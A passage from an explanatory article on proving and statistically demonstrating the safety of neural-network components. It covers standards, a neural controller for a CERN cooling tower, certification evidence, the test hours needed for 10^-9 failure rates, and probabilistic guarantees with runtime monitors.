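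| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Recommended, according to Fink and colleagues |
| EASA guidance | Aviation | Optional |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Aircraft systems with machine learning | Still a draft; one possible method |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Not mentioned |

### A cooling tower at CERN

An experimental neural network at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, regulates a cooling tower for the Large Hadron Collider. It imitates a conventional controller that solves an optimisation problem before each action, which takes much more computation than running the network.

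López-Miguel and colleagues verified selected properties of this network in 2023. Fink and colleagues describe one of them, which was that the network can make the fan run within a given range of speeds. This property says that a suitable input exists, whereas verifiers prove statements about all inputs. The solution is to give the verifier the opposite statement:

$$\text{for all } x:\quad \text{fan speed}(x) < v_\text{min} \;\text{ or }\; \text{fan speed}(x) > v_\text{max}$$

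Here the engineers want the verifier to find a counterexample, which is an input that puts the fan speed in the desired range. If the verifier instead proves that no such input exists, the network can never use that range, and something probably went wrong in training.

This check on a controller is useful, but it covers only a single decision, not the temperature an hour later. Verifying a safety requirement such as "the water never exceeds 60 °C" would require one of the closed-loop methods and a model of the tower. Fink and colleagues also found general-purpose model checkers unsuitable for deep networks, because there are too many states and floating-point arithmetic takes too much computation.

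IEC 61511 gives no criteria for deciding whether a neural network may perform a safety function, which properties must be proved, or how much weight to give even a closed-loop proof. A plant can still use a network for ordinary control and leave emergency shutdown to a conventional system, an arrangement similar to a Simplex architecture.

Fink and colleagues use a procedure from the newer standards. A safety engineer states the requirement after a risk analysis, a control engineer turns it into limits on measurable quantities, and a formal methods expert translates those limits into a verifier's language. The three often misunderstand each other and have to repeat the process several times. CERN now plans to apply the new standards to its own neural network projects for the first time.

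### Has a proof helped a product get approved?

EASA states that certification projects already use its first two AI concept papers through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a product with features that the existing rules do not cover. It does not name the products or describe their evidence. Cofer, Fink and colleagues and the National Academies also do not name any fielded or approved product whose certification relied on a proof about a neural network. Developers rarely publish their certification files, so such a product could exist, but these sources give no example of how a regulator weighed such a proof.

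The collision-avoidance demonstration that Cofer presented is closer to practice. Monitoring software predicted where the network's plan would take the aircraft and could switch to a backup planner. The designers had analysed the network with a verifier, but they did not rely on a proof about it. They also tested this monitoring safeguard with a deliberately defective network.

### Three billion hours without a failure

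The alternative to a worst-case proof is a statistical argument that failures are rare enough. In aviation, the usual limit for the most serious failures is $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. Suppose a system's true failure rate is $\varepsilon$ per hour, and failures in different hours are independent. The chance that it passes a test of $N$ hours without a failure is

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^N$$

To have 95% confidence that the rate is below $\varepsilon$, this chance must be at most 5%. For $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$,

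$$N = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 10^{-9})} \approx 3.0 \times 10^9$$

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need about 342 years to accumulate three billion hours, and a single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If the developers retrained the network, they would have to start again unless they could show that the old results still applied.

The same formula gives a manageable number of tests for less demanding tasks. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a limit of $10^{-4}$ failures per item for robots that handle objects. Handling about 30,000 items without a failure would be enough for 95% confidence that the failure rate is below this limit.

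A proof can cover an event that happens once in a billion hours as easily as one that happens every day. But as in a chain of contracts, a proof about one part cannot offset the failure rates of the others. If tests can only show that the brakes in the braking example fail less than once in 100,000 hours, the evidence supports no lower failure rate for the whole branch.

### Proving a probability

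Some researchers want to combine the rigour of proofs with the realism of statistics. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, distinguish two views of safety. On the binary view, engineers find the boundary within which a system is safe and operate it only there. Bensalem and colleagues think this works mainly for simpler systems without AI. They favour the probabilistic view, on which safety is a matter of measured failure rates, and propose guarantees of the form

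$$P(\text{err} \le \varepsilon) > 1 - \delta$$

Here err is the chance that the system violates a requirement, $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable chance, and $\delta$ is the risk that the estimate is wrong because the test data happened to be unrepresentative.

They argue that for conventional software, engineers can at least hope for a program without any faults, because they have precise requirements to check it against. In neural networks, failures are too easy to find for that hope to be realistic. They therefore attach the guarantee to a network together with a runtime monitor:

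1. The developers record the network's internal values for many inputs and note whether each decision was correct.
2. They group similar records and enclose each group in a box. Boxes with correct decisions are positive and boxes with wrong ones are negative.
3. During operation, the monitor accepts a decision if the new internal values fall in a positive box and rejects it if they fall in a negative one.
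4. The number of records in a box gives a statistical limit on the error there. A separate test estimates how often new inputs will fall in any of the boxes.

The developers need new inputs to calculate the limit for a box, because they drew the box around the old ones.

The proposal is incomplete because Bensalem and colleagues leave to future work the derivation that combines the two estimates into one guarantee. They also concede that such a guarantee is weaker than a proof that no failure can occur, which they consider infeasible because nobody can foresee every environment. A more basic difficulty is that very low error rates remain hard to demonstrate even with a monitor. Showing an error rate of $10^{-9}$ in a single box would still take three billion test inputs, all handled correctly. A stricter monitor reduces the risk but rejects more decisions, and one that rejects every decision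 is safe but useless.

He and colleagues give proofs a larger part. They divide all situations into a set $\Omega$, where a formal method proves that the system never fails, and the rest, where statistics must show that the remaining risk is below a threshold $\theta$. Most of the statistical testing would take place in simulation, so their condition has four terms:

$$\text{observed failure rate} + \text{sampling error} + \text{system gap} + \text{environment gap} \;<\; \theta$$

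The system gap is the error in the estimated risk caused by the simulated car behaving differently from the real one. The environment gap is the error caused by differences between simulation and reality in traffic, weather and everything else around the car.

Suppose $\Omega$ covers 99% of driving time and the target is $10^{-9}$ failures per hour overall. In the other 1%, the car can fail up to once per 10 million hours and still meet the target, and 30 million failure-free hours in those conditions are enough to support that rate. It would take three billion hours of ordinary driving to accumulate them, so the proof saves no road testing by itself. It helps only if engineers can create the difficult conditions on purpose, which mostly means simulating them.

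Engineers can also make rare failures more common in simulation. With importance sampling, they might make emergency stops 1,000 times as frequent as on real roads and count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. This reduces the sampling error but not the other two gaps. He and colleagues acknowledge that both gaps are hard to calculate, because engineers have limited information about the real system and no explicit description of how often each situation occurs.

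Their conclusion that provable probabilistic safety is as reliable as a deterministic proof is therefore premature. It would be justified if someone proved limits on the two gaps, which they present as a research problem. They suggest, among other things, enlarging $\Omega$ by describing situations with fewer variables, but they admit this may leave out some rare cases, and a proof that omits those cases would not cover all of $\Omega$.

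They also exclude most attacks on the system from their discussion. A low failure rate gives little protection against an attacker who deliberately causes rare situations.

### The National Academies' findings

The National Academies conclude that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards, partly because training tends to reduce the overall error rate by accepting more errors in rare situations. A component with a low average error rate can therefore still have a dangerous weakness, just as a conformal guarantee can hold on average while errors are common in fog.

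They recommend dividing the operating conditions into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and setting a required accuracy for each, with lower error rates where errors do more harm. A separate team should collect the verification data to avoid repeating the developers' oversights.

The National Academies are sceptical of formal methods. They write that existing robustness proofs cover only narrow kinds of attack and do not scale to large networks, which forces engineers to rely on testing. Tools in the 2026 verifier competition proved properties of a network with 138 million weights, which qualifies the claim about scale. Those properties were again about small changes to particular images, so the objection about narrow kinds of attack still stands.

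Testing also has a gap, according to the National Academies. A car needs one detector for unfamiliar objects and another to recognise when it has left its operational design domain. Developers can test these detectors only on examples they have thought of, and nobody can check before deployment whether those examples represent what the car will encounter. The dry-road row of the braking example has the same gap, because the rain sensor has to recognise every kind of slippery road, including ice on a dry day.

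The National Academies therefore want developers to keep collecting new situations after deployment and to retrain the system on them. After each retraining, they have to redo the proof in the second row or show that the old one still holds.
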